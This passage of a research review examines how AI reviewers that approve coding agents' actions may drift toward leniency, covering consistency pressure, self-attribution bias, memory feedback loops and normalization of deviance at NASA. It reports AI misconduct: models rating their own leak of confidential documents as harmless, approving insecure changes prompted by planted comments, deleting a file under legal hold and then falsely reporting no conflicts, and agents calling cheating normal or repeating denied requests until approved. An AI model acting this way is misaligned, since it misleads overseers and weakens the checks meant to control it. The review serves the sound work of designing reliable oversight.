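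In half of the trials, the conversation included Gemma's original answer. In the other half, the researchers replaced the answer with "xx". Gemma had no other record of it, so this erased its memory of the choice, something researchers can't do with human subjects.

Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see the original and in 32.5% when it couldn't. Nearly all of the changes came after contrary advice:

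| Advice | Changed, original answer hidden | Changed, original answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Against the original answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| For the original answer | almost 0% | 0% |

The study doesn't give the 12% directly, but it follows from the other figures.

When Gemma got no advice, it had no new information for its second answer. Some of its answers still changed when it couldn't see the original, because its output is partly random and small changes in a prompt can affect it. Showing the original answer may have reduced this noise, but it also raised Gemma's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model gave to each option. Gemma's confidence in its original answer stayed about the same on average when the answer was hidden, but rose by about 21 percentage points when it was visible, with no new evidence to justify the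 increase. Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias, the tendency to think better of an option because one has chosen it.

Gemma also gave contrary advice too much weight. Suppose a model is 90% sure of an answer, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to about 79%. With the original answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, which would lower it to about 63% in this example. Gemma gave supporting advice roughly the right weight. An adviser no better than a coin toss should have had no influence, but it changed most of the answers in which Gemma was less than 77% confident.

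Seeing its own answer can make a model's confidence more accurate, but only because these two biases partly cancel out. After contrary advice, Gemma's confidence in its original answer was on average 30 points too low when it couldn't see that answer, but only 9 points too high when it could.

### Whose answer it was

Kumaran and colleagues ran three further experiments to find out why the visible answer had this effect. To test whether Gemma simply copied the answer without rereading the question, they asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it should get right every time, and in some trials replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these planted answers but only 8.8% of its own, so it must have been rereading the question.

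The researchers also tested whether Gemma kept its visible answers because anything written in the prompt outweighs what the model knows from training. They invented a set of cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that Gemma needed no outside knowledge. It still changed its answer less often when it could see the original (17.2% of trials) than when it couldn't (33.2%), much as before.

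In the last experiment, the researchers told Gemma that the original answer came from another language model of similar size. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that could be due to chance. If the earlier effect had been anchoring, it should have persisted even when the answer was attributed to another model. The published prompt shows new wording only in the later user message, so the answer apparently still appeared where the model's own reply would be. If so, briefly telling Gemma that another model wrote the answer was enough to remove the effect.

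The comparison is imperfect because the new wording also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which may have given Gemma a reason to discount the answer. The original prompt included no such remark about Gemma's own accuracy. Still, the result is the best evidence that consistency pressure is separate from anchoring.

### Replications and newer models

The other models in the study showed a similar bias. Seeing the original answer made them less likely to change it, by about 17 percentage points for Gemma 3 27B, 15 for GPT-4o and 25 for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. But seeing the answer made little difference when GPT-4o received contrary advice. It changed its answer 83.8% of the time when the original was visible and 87.9% when it was hidden.

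All of these models are now well behind the current ones, and there seems to be no direct replication on a recent model. The closest study is *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), which is about confidence. They gave models a multiple-choice question and an answer, then asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either in the model's own turn or in the user's message.

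Six open models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn. The average increase was 16, 18 or 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. The researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2, a newer model than any Kumaran and colleagues used, and found increases of 8, 11 and 22 points.

The researchers asked about all four options for each question, so a model's confidence in them should have added up to 100%. The open models' totals averaged between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they came from the model. The models were overconfident in both cases, but more so about what looked like their own answers. Sycophancy would have had the opposite effect, making the models more confident in the user's answers.

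For some of these measurements, the prompt also changed "the answer" to "your answer", so the position of the text may not account for the whole difference. The study didn't test whether the models would change their answers, but it does show that some form of choice-supportive bias was still present in a model from late 2025. In a later paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) argues that the confidence a model reports reflects its commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is right.

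### From one question to a different one

A reviewer usually faces a new request rather than a repeated one. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) tested whether a model's answer to one question affects its answer to another. The study gave 22 open models, with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters, pairs of yes-or-no questions about each of 120 subjects such as foods, animals and pastimes. One pair asked whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding.

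Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply to the earlier question, then measured how likely it was to say yes to the later one. The measure is the log-odds of a yes:

ℓ = log *p*(Yes) − log *p*(No).

The coupling between an earlier question *q*₁ and a later question *q*₂ is the difference that the earlier answer *a*₁ makes:

κ(*q*₁, *q*₂) = ℓ(*q*₂ | *a*₁ = Yes) − ℓ(*q*₂ | *a*₁ = No).

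Suppose a model has a 60% chance of calling chess physically demanding after saying it is a sport, and a 40% chance after saying it isn't. The coupling is log(0.6/0.4) − log(0.4/0.6), or about 0.81. A coupling of zero means the earlier answer made no difference, and a negative one means an earlier yes made a later yes less likely.

The two versions of each conversation differed by exactly one token, so that token must have caused any difference in the later answer. On average, it changed the probability of a yes by 6 to 22 percentage points in every model except one of the smallest, where it changed the probability by 71 points.

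### A single direction inside the model

Armstrong also looked for the cause inside the models. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. Let *h*(Yes) be the list at the inserted answer when that answer is yes, and *h*(No) the list when it is no. The difference *h*(Yes) − *h*(No) is an arrow in that space, which Armstrong calls the question's commitment direction.

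The more closely the commitment directions of two questions pointed the same way, the more positive the coupling between the questions tended to be. Averaging the directions over many questions gave one shared direction for each model. Armstrong then removed this direction while the model was running. If *g* is an arrow of length one along the shared direction, and *m* is the usual amount of it in ordinary text, the edit replaces each list *h* with

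*h* − (*h*·*g* − *m*)*g*.

This sets the amount of *g* to its usual value and leaves everything else in the list unchanged, so *g* can no longer carry information about the earlier answer. With this edit applied across a range of layers, at most 17% of the coupling remained in any model, and about 6% remained on average. Removing a random direction left most or all of the coupling. So within each model, the effect of an earlier answer on a later one seems to depend largely on a single direction, which is the same for a pair of questions about a food as for a pair about an animal.

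This isn't yet a practical remedy. An operator would need access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models don't normally give to customers. The edit can also have side effects. Even a gentler version, which left the first token alone, reversed more than a third of two of the Qwen3 models' answers to standalone questions. Armstrong advises against using the edit without testing it on the intended task.

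### Answers that push the other way

An earlier yes often made a later yes less likely, although the name "consistency pressure" suggests the opposite. This happened for more than half of the pairs in 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow instructions and hold conversations). Some of these cases are reasonable. For example, if chess is a sport, that may count against its being mainly a hobby.

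To test the models' reactions more directly, Armstrong pushed each model's internal state a fixed distance towards "yes" along the shared direction and recorded what happened to the later answer. For some questions the push made a yes less likely. This was more common in instruction-tuned models than in the base models they came from:

| Model | Questions that moved the opposite way, base model | Same, instruction-tuned version |
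|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 43% |

The share was 96% in a later instruction-tuned release of Qwen3-4B. Across the 17 instruction-tuned models in this test, it ranged from 0% to 96% and was more than half in eight of them.

The system prompt can matter as much as the model. When Armstrong tested the later Qwen3-4B release, 12% of pairs had a positive coupling if the prompt told the model to answer as a member of the public taking a survey, compared with 81% if it described a helpful assistant. A developer who changed a reviewer's instructions could therefore reverse the effect of its earlier approvals without noticing.

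Other research has found that earlier judgements can push later ones the opposite way. In a study by Chen and colleagues (2024), described in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), models rated how relevant documents were to a search and gave lower scores to those that came after highly relevant ones. This looks like an effect of contrast between the documents rather than pressure to be consistent, but both could occur in a long session.

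Armstrong's questions all had yes-or-no answers, both questions in a pair concerned the same subject, and the models hadn't chosen the earlier answers themselves. Chess is even less like approving a coding agent's network requests. But the results show that we can't assume an earlier approval will make a model more lenient towards the next request.

### Rating one's own actions

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied models that check their own work, such as a coding agent that writes a change and then says whether it is safe to merge. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the prompt implies that the model took it. They tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

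In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote fixes for real software bugs and rated how likely each was to be correct. It gave the ratings in three ways: in a new conversation with the fix in the user's message, in answer to a follow-up question in the conversation where it had written the fix, and in the same reply as the fix. The researchers ran the projects' own tests to find out which fixes worked.

They used the AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working fixes from faulty ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

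| Where GPT-5 rated its own fix | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 |
| Follow-up question | 0.92 |
| Same reply as the fix | 0.89 |

GPT-5 would put about one in a hundred such pairs in the wrong order in a new conversation, about eight in a hundred with a follow-up question, and about eleven in the same reply. Its ratings of faulty fixes rose more than its ratings of working ones, so a stricter pass mark wouldn't fully solve the problem.

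The bias also affected judgements about safety. The researchers planted comments in code that led models to write insecure changes, and in one setting a model was five times as likely to approve such a change when the change appeared to be its own. In another test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared to be its own action. Large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting a model reason more didn't consistently reduce the bias.

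Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The researchers put the same insecure change in the user's message and either said that the model had written it, said that another model had, or didn't mention the author. The average scores were usually within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The bias appeared when the change was in the model's own earlier turn.

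This seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a statement about who wrote the answer removed the effect. But that answer apparently still appeared in the model's own turn, while Khullar and colleagues' statement was about code in the user's message. Perhaps such a statement can stop a model from treating text in its own turn as its own, but can't make it treat the user's text that way. No experiment has tested both cases on the same task.

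### Recognising one's own work

The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes as though it had written them, its AUROC was 0.99, as good as in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues conclude that a model somehow recognises its own work. They warn that a test with ready-made examples can therefore overstate how well a model will judge its own work in use.

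The pattern varied across tests. In 200 computer-use scenarios, such as phishing emails and fake virus warnings, models also underrated the risk of actions they hadn't produced but that were placed in their own turn of the conversation. In a test with essays written by others, seven of ten models judged an essay more harshly when it appeared to be their own.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a strong effect even though they had inserted every answer themselves, including ones the model wouldn't have chosen. One possible explanation is that a model can't tell its own answer from someone else's when the answer is a single letter, whereas a long piece of code contains clues to who wrote it. A reviewer's verdict combines a short decision with a longer written reason, so it resembles both.

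### From actions to verdicts

An AI reviewer's own earlier answers are its verdicts, not the agent's actions. Khullar and colleagues' results therefore apply directly to an agent that checks itself within one conversation, but not to Codex's reviewer or Claude Code's classifier, which judge actions from a separate context. The study suggests moving the action to a new context as a remedy, and this worked well even when the same model had written the code. That is some reassurance for companies that run an agent and its reviewer on the same model, although a new context doesn't remove errors that both would make.

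The study doesn't show whether a reviewer rates an action as safer because it approved a similar one earlier. Such an effect is plausible, since in both cases the model's judgement comes after something in its own turn. But a model that calls its own code dangerous is criticising what it has just done, whereas a reviewer that refuses a new request contradicts itself only if the request closely resembles one it approved.

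Kumaran and colleagues' results carry over more easily, because the model in their experiments had given the earlier answer itself. They apply best when a reviewer considers the same action again. For example, if a security scanner reports that a software package is malicious after a reviewer has approved its installation, a reviewer that can see its earlier approval may be slower to withdraw it than one that has to judge the package afresh. This is an inference from questions about latitude, but both situations involve an earlier choice followed by evidence against it.

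The same pressure can make a reviewer safer after a refusal. Suppose a stateless reviewer reversed itself about 12% of the time, as Gemma did without advice. Codex stops an agent after three denials in a row, so an agent that had received one denial could repeat its request twice more and would have about a 23% chance of approval. The chance should be much lower for a plainly dangerous request, because Gemma mostly changed answers it had given with low confidence. A reviewer shown its earlier refusal might not reverse it at all without new information.

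Agents can also argue against a refusal. If a reviewer gives contrary advice two or three times its proper weight, these objections may succeed too often, and a visible record of the refusal would make the reviewer somewhat less likely to reverse it. However, the adviser in the experiment had a stated accuracy and no interest in the outcome. A reviewer might discount objections from an agent that obviously wants permission.

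The evidence is weaker for new requests. Armstrong's results suggest that earlier approvals could make a reviewer either more or less lenient. The shift Temkit found was small, and *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* reports that such shifts were largest where the model was uncertain. Consistency pressure is therefore a more convincing explanation for a reviewer that defends a particular old approval than for one that grows more lenient in general.

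A developer who wants to measure this pressure should use verdicts the reviewer itself issued. If models recognise their own reasoning as they seem to recognise their own code, a test with invented verdicts would understate the pressure.

### Verdicts as notes or as conversation

A developer can keep a reviewer's earlier verdict in the reviewer's own turns, as Codex does, or copy it into a note that the reviewer reads as part of its input. No published experiment seems to compare the two for an AI reviewer. The closest evidence suggests that a note such as "you approved this on Monday" may put less pressure on the reviewer to stay consistent. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were less confident in an answer when it appeared in the user's message, and they recommend moving it there. In Khullar and colleagues' experiments, most of the bias disappeared when the action appeared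 in the user's message, even if the prompt named the model as its author.

But notes would still influence the reviewer in other ways. In Yao and colleagues' tests, past decisions strongly affected close calls, even though the prompt presented those decisions as records rather than the model's own replies. Anchoring and majority-label bias can occur even when the model didn't write what it reads. Moving a verdict log from the reviewer's own turns into notes might therefore remove one source of leniency but leave a larger one.

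Codex's reminder to treat earlier reviews as context rather than precedent doesn't change who appears to have written them. Kumaran and colleagues' experiment suggests trying a reminder that attributes the old verdicts to another reviewer instead. That would be accurate if a different model had issued them, and a developer could easily compare the two reminders on the same requests.

Replacing a conversation with notes doesn't have to make a model's work much worse. When *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) replaced all of a model's earlier replies in real conversations with one-sentence summaries, later replies were often as good as with the full history, and the prompts were about an eighth as long. The study also found that errors in earlier replies could spread to later ones.

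*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) expresses this problem as an inequality. If *U* is everything the user has said and *A* is everything the model has replied, then on average

*p*(correct | *U*, *A*) < *p*(correct | *U*).

Its explanation is that each reply contains the model's interpretation of the task at that time, and an early misinterpretation can persist even after the user has supplied the information to correct it. A reviewer that misunderstood what a user had authorised could likewise repeat the error if it kept reading its own explanation. However, the inequality describes an average over conversations in which the user reveals the task bit by bit, and a reviewer may sometimes need its old explanation to understand a follow-up request.

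Notes can introduce errors, especially if a model writes them. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a user made a passing remark during a chat about something else, such as organising a garage, and a model then wrote notes for later use. Depending on the model, 78% to 100% of the notes recorded the remark as information about the user, for example that numbers or forms made them anxious. Without the remark, at most 5% of notes mentioned anything similar. Of the five models, only DeepSeek clearly changed its later answers because of the remark itself, beyond the effect of having any earlier chat and notes. If a reviewer's notes work similarly, they could keep describing an agent as reckless because of one refused request, or as careful because of one careful explanation.

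Quoting the original words seems to reduce this kind of distortion. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026) compared free-text notes with records that had a separate field for what the user had said. A model's decisions matched those it made from the user's own sentence 218 times when it read the records and 176 times when it read the notes. The test was exploratory and concerned facts about users. For a reviewer, the equivalent would be to store the exact request and the decision and leave out any general description of the agent.

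## Gradual acceptance of deviation

A reviewer can become lenient in steps so small that none of them looks like a mistake. It approves a request slightly outside the rules, nothing visibly goes wrong, and a slightly larger departure then looks normal. *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, by the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1997), describes how this happened at NASA and calls it the normalization of deviance. Normalization requires each approval to change the standard for the next, whereas a single earlier verdict can pull the next one towards it without changing the standard.

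### The O-ring decisions before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven astronauts died. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, and hot gas escaped through it. A presidential commission found that NASA had kept flying for years despite recurring damage to these rings. Its report led the public to believe that managers had broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

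Vaughan studied the original records and came to a different conclusion. NASA's managers had followed every rule for launch decisions, and the engineers who objected to the final launch had themselves recommended flying in the earlier years. In her account, the team responsible for the boosters repeated the same sequence:

1. **Warning.** A booster came back with damage that the engineers had not predicted, and they recorded it as a potential danger.
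2. **Review.** They analysed the damage and looked for its cause.
3. **Acceptance.** They concluded that the risk was acceptable and officially recommended another flight.
4. **Flight.** The shuttle flew and came back safely.

At the next review, the team compared any new damage with the damage it had already accepted, rather than with the original expectation of no damage. Vaughan considers the first acceptance the critical one because it set the precedent for the rest. Each later decision seemed minor, and the people making them saw only in hindsight that they all went in the same direction.

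Several conditions made each step look reasonable. The engineers expected problems, because the design was new and the shuttle needed repairs after every flight. A 1981 NASA document set out how to decide which remaining risks were acceptable. The engineers also had an analysis showing that if the first O-ring failed, a second one would seal the joint.

The warnings were hard to interpret too. Sometimes the engineers found a cause, such as a piece of lint on a ring, fixed it, and then saw several flights without damage. In January 1985, after three very cold nights, they found the worst damage so far, but they couldn't show that the cold had caused it and didn't expect such weather again. By the middle of that year the rings were eroding on every flight. The team had adopted a procedure that positioned the rings better but made erosion more likely, so they took the regular erosion as a sign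 that they understood the joint.

Stopping also required stronger evidence than continuing. NASA's funding depended on keeping to the schedule, and its engineers were expected to support their arguments with numerical data, so a bad feeling about the rings was not enough to stop a launch. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against flying in such cold weather. All but two of the engineers agreed that the analysis behind this advice was flawed and unlikely to convince the managers.

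NASA also held a formal, adversarial review before each flight. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that this didn't help because the senior reviewers relied on the booster team's information and analysis, and so approved what the team had already accepted. NASA later made the same mistake with foam that broke off during launches, until a piece of it fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia in 2003. An AI reviewer that learns about an action mainly from the agent's own account is in a similar position to those senior reviewers.

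### Fatigue and other uses of the term

Fatigue can lead to the same approvals. A tired reviewer still has the old standard but doesn't look closely enough to apply it, whereas a reviewer whose standard has moved may examine a request carefully and still approve it. Asking a reviewer to look again should therefore help show whether fatigue or a changed standard led to the approval. NASA's staff worked evenings and weekends and may well have been tired, but they analysed the O-ring damage in detail, so inattention doesn't explain why they accepted it.

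Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, uses Vaughan's term for something closer to fatigue. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he compares people who approve AI agents' actions to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but respond to fewer after weeks of false alarms. The nurses pay less attention, though their idea of what counts as an emergency may not have changed.

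The security researcher Johann Rehberger applies the term "normalization of deviance" to companies. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes his argument that companies have come to treat unreliable model output as safe because nobody has yet attacked them successfully. This is closer to Vaughan's meaning, but it describes a shift in the company's standard. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) makes a similar conceptual, untested argument about AI developers. An AI reviewer's standard could drift even if the company using it stayed cautious.

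### How far the limit can move

A simple model shows why the reviewer's reference point matters so much. It was made up for this report as an illustration.

Suppose we can measure how far a request departs from the rules on a single scale, with 0 for full compliance. The reviewer approves anything up to one unit above its reference point, and the agent always asks for as much as the reviewer will approve. The record begins with one fully compliant case at 0. The approved requests then stand at these levels:

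| Reference point | 1st request | 2nd | 3rd | 10th | 100th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of all past cases | 1 | 1.5 | 1.83 | 2.93 | 5.2 |
| Average of the last nine cases | 1 | 1.5 | 1.83 | 3.14 | 21.2 |
| Last approved case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 |

If a reviewer allows requests to exceed the written rule by one unit and compares each request with that rule, the limit stays at one unit. If it instead compares each request with the last one it approved, every request can be one unit above the previous one, and the hundredth can be 100 units above the rule.

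The average of all past cases moves more slowly. Before the second request, the record contains cases at 0 and 1. Their average is 0.5, so the limit is 1.5. The average of 0, 1 and 1.5 is about 0.83, so the third request can reach 1.83. Each new case is one unit above the average, but as the record grows, one case changes the average less. The *n*th request stands at

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*,

which is about 5.2 for the hundredth. This sum has no upper bound, but it doesn't pass 10 until after more than 12,000 requests.

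When the limit is based on the last nine cases, it soon rises by a steady amount, *c*, with each request. The average of those nine cases is then the level of five requests ago, which is 5*c* below the new request. The new request is also exactly one unit above that average, so 5*c* = 1 and *c* = 0.2. Over 100 requests, the limit rises by 20 units, plus about one more because it rises faster at the start.

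The reference point can drift even if the agent doesn't push it. If the agent's requests fell at random within one unit on either side of the last approved case, the reference point would typically be about five units from where it began after 100 approvals, though it would be as likely to have fallen as risen. An agent that keeps looking for the easiest way to finish its task would probably push in one direction, even without planning to wear the reviewer down.

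### Which reference point a language model uses

A language model with memory probably uses several reference points at once, and the software around it largely determines which ones. A reviewer given only the policy can compare a request with nothing else except what it learned in training. In Yao and colleagues' tests, every prompt contained the written policy, but records of past decisions on nearly identical requests still changed many close calls, so the models were using those decisions as a second standard.

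The software's search method could bring the reference point close to the last approved case, because it usually retrieves the past cases most similar to the new request. If an agent's requests gradually become riskier, the most similar cases will be its latest ones. A search that returns three cases would then make the reference point roughly the average of the last three. In the simple model, the limit would rise by half a unit per request, to about 50 after 100 requests. Thousands of ordinary cases in the log would do little to prevent this, because the search would rarely retrieve them.

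Some results from Yao and colleagues suggest that a history of sound decisions wouldn't start this process. In one test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided three clear cases before a close call in the same conversation. It approved the close call 9 percentage points less often after three cases that deserved approval than after three that deserved denial. The difference could be due to chance, but the test showed no sign that a run of correct approvals made the model more lenient.

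As the limit moved, a drifting log would contain more approved requests that the policy should have ruled out. Undeserved approvals like these were the kind that made DeepSeek more lenient. The first few mistakes may therefore matter most, much as Vaughan says of the first acceptance at NASA.

### When a correct exception leads to a violation

A model can also make a mistake after a correct approval. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that run on a user's device and decide whether to carry out requests from a larger cloud model. Each small model is in effect an AI reviewer that keeps its history for one session.

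In one task, the reviewer received ten requests to delete old files. The seventh file was under a legal hold, so deleting it was a violation. In half of the sessions, the third file was ordinary. In the other half, it had been under a legal hold that the legal department had since lifted, and the reviewer was right to delete it. Everything else was the same.

All 13 models committed the violation more often after the lifted hold or a similar exception in another task, although for two of them the increase could be due to chance. The violation rate of Nemotron-3.5-Lightning rose from 5% to 53%, and that of Qwen3.5-9B from under 1% to 23%. At the other extreme, Seed-OSS-36B went from 0% to about 0.3%. Tian and colleagues report each model's results at the sampling settings that produced the largest effect, so these figures are closer to a worst case than an average.

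The researchers also edited the record to find out which parts of it influenced the models. When the edited record showed the reviewer skipping the file with the lifted hold, the reviewer became more likely to skip the restricted file too. The same edit to an ordinary file had about a fifth of the effect. In a refund task, violations became more common as the size of an earlier approved refund approached that of the forbidden one. The models seemed to follow the most similar past case, which is also how a series of small steps would lead a reviewer away from its rule.

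But one exception was enough to produce the effect, and three more added little. Under normalization of deviance, each approval should move the limit again. Tian and colleagues' extra exceptions were similar to the first, though, rather than progressively larger departures from a rule, so the test doesn't show how far a model would go if the exceptions kept growing.

When the researchers asked models for a verdict before acting, most of those models wrote that the restricted item was allowed. Like NASA's engineers, they weren't knowingly breaking a rule. Stating the current status of every item in the prompt removed at least 87% of the effect, so the models had apparently treated the new item as covered by the earlier exception instead of checking it.

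One model deleted a file that was still on legal hold, then wrote in its summary, "No legal hold conflicts encountered". If the software had saved that summary, the next session would have started with a false record that the deletion was properly authorised.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) describes how notes from harmless sessions can create such a problem. In its example, a user tells an agent to "go ahead, no need to check with me" about one thing, and the agent records this for later sessions as a general instruction not to ask for confirmation before acting. Keeping the note accurate doesn't fully solve this, because an agent can still infer a broader rule from a note that states the right limits.

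A model may not need a history to regard a deviation as normal. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) examined agents that had cheated on a task. Among those that had received a message from a deviant peer, 13.7% described the cheating as normal or common practice, compared with 3.4% of those whose peer was silent. Based on a single chat message, one agent told its user that it was "Following the team's established practice". These agents were doing tasks, not reviewing them, but a reviewer that reads an agent's explanations could also come to see deviations as normal.

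### Errors that return through memory

At NASA, each accepted flaw became part of the evidence for the next decision. Software can create a similar loop when it saves a model's output and later shows it to the model as an example. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that store each completed task with its result. When a new task arrives, the software adds the most similar stored tasks to the prompt.

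Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a stored task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored result. They call this experience-following. It helps when the stored result is right, but when the result is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error, and the software may then save the new result as another bad example. A larger memory is also more likely to contain a close match, so the agent follows stored results more closely as the memory grows.

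The researchers compared four policies for what to store, using agents that answered questions about medical records, planned a car's path and identified attacks on a network. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model. The success rates were:

| What the memory kept | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
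| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

For two of the three agents, saving everything was clearly worse than saving nothing new. To check whether stored errors were to blame, the researchers gave the driving agent the same retrieved tasks with the correct results filled in. It did better than the agents with uncorrected memories, and the gap grew over time when those agents had saved either all results or all those a model approved.

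A log of a reviewer's approvals is most like the third policy, because a model decides what counts as a success. That policy almost doubled the success rate on medical records but made the driving agent worse than it was with only the starting examples. So adding to memory doesn't always make an agent worse, even with an imperfect filter, but the quality of the filter matters a great deal.

The errors in this study had no common direction, but drift towards leniency requires errors that mostly favour approval. A reviewer's log might create that bias by retaining more mistaken approvals than mistaken refusals. An agent that is wrongly refused can try again, or its user can step in, so the mistake may be corrected. A mistaken approval that does no visible harm is more likely to stay in the log as a success.

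Removing a known mistake from an agent's memory may not undo its effects. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes errors that only affect an agent's behaviour from errors that also influence the new notes it writes. By the time someone finds a bad approval, later notes may already reflect it, even if none of them mentions it.

### Accumulated context and changed beliefs

A long context with no past decisions in it can still change a model's behavior. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas, safety questions and political issues, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked again. They also had the models choose actions that implied a position, because a model's actions may not match its stated views.

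After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 changed its stated position on 54.7% of the moral and safety questions and its choice of action on 40.6%. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 were 24.9% and 40.0%. Reading had a smaller effect. After reading long texts on one side of politics, Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2% of the political questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%.

When one model tried to persuade another over two to ten rounds, most of the change in the second model's stated positions came early, but the change in its actions kept growing. If a reviewer behaved the same way, asking it to state its policy after a few reviews could miss a later change in what it approves.

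In a further test, the researchers removed the sentences most relevant to each question from the political texts. This didn't consistently reduce the change in the two models they tested. The models therefore seem to have responded to the general outlook of the texts as well as to particular arguments, which is a little like cultural capture.

However, a change of position isn't necessarily a move towards leniency. Geng and colleagues chose safety questions on which the models disagreed, and Claude often persuaded its partner that a request was harmful. Some of the changes may also be noise, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Still, the readers' positions did tend to move towards the politics of the text, and earlier work that Geng and colleagues review found that multi-turn conversations can make models more vulnerable to attempts to get around their safeguards.

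### Whether lucky successes make models careless

Each safe landing strengthened NASA's belief that the O-rings were an acceptable risk. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether language models make a similar mistake. The study used 256 invented tasks, each with two tools that did the same job, one more reliable than the other. In the previous run, an agent had picked either the better or the worse tool and either succeeded or failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, then read the lesson in a new session and chose a tool.

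If the worse tool had happened to succeed, the lesson had almost no influence on the next choice, making the worse tool about 0.2 percentage points more likely on the study's main measure. If the better tool had happened to fail, the models switched to the worse one in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note. Five of the 11 models, including the recent Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed little or no effect even after a failure.

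This counts against the idea that models relax after a success. They were more inclined to overreact to a failure. But the models could see each tool's success rate over at least 180 earlier runs, which made one lucky result easy to discount. NASA's engineers had no such record for launches in freezing weather, and a reviewer with only a log of its own approvals doesn't know how often those approvals led to harm. Nakayashiki also tested only a single success, while drift would involve a long run of them.

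### Reasons to expect less drift in AI reviewers

Developers can put the full written policy in every prompt, so that the reviewer never has to work out the rule from past cases. In the simple model, this stops the drift even if the reviewer gives the rule only a little weight. Suppose its reference point is 10% the written rule and 90% the last approved case. The limit then rises from 1 to 1.9 and 2.71, but each step is smaller than the one before, and it never passes 10. If the rule and the last case count equally, the limit never passes 2. In general, when the rule has weight *w*, the limit *L* stops rising where

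*L* = 1 + (1 − *w*)*L*, so *L* = 1/*w*.

Yao and colleagues found some evidence of such a ceiling. For requests that DeepSeek always refused when shown no past cases, changing the past decisions from "deny" to "approve" had no detectable effect. A series of approvals might therefore lead a reviewer to approve doubtful requests, but have no further effect once the requests became plainly forbidden. However, the past cases in this test resembled a different request under the same policy, and cases closer to the request under review might have had more influence.

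A written policy offers less protection when it leaves the important judgement to whoever applies it. NASA's managers followed their rules, but the rules let the team decide how much damage was acceptable, and the team gradually accepted more. A policy that forbids "unnecessary" network access similarly lets the reviewer decide what is necessary, so past approvals can influence the decision. They have much less influence when the policy forbids sending any file outside the company.

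A precise rule may not be enough either. Tian and colleagues left the rule out of the prompt in their main tests, which could have exaggerated the effect. But in a customer-service test, they gave the models an explicit rule against restoring suspended phone lines after the contract had ended, and let them reason first. All four models broke the rule more often just after correctly restoring another line than after a different kind of permitted change.

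An AI reviewer also has no career to protect and no budget that depends on approving the next request, so it doesn't face one of the main pressures in Vaughan's account. Brandwine sees a disadvantage in this. The Next Web reports him as saying that agents don't fear losing a job or going to jail. Without those fears, a reviewer has no personal reason to avoid a bad approval.

AI reviewers don't tire, which is an advantage and is consistent with the steady performance of Anthropic's classifier over long coding sessions. But fatigue is only one cause of leniency, and a reviewer could read its thousandth request as carefully as its first and still judge it against the wrong standard.

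### The missing experiment

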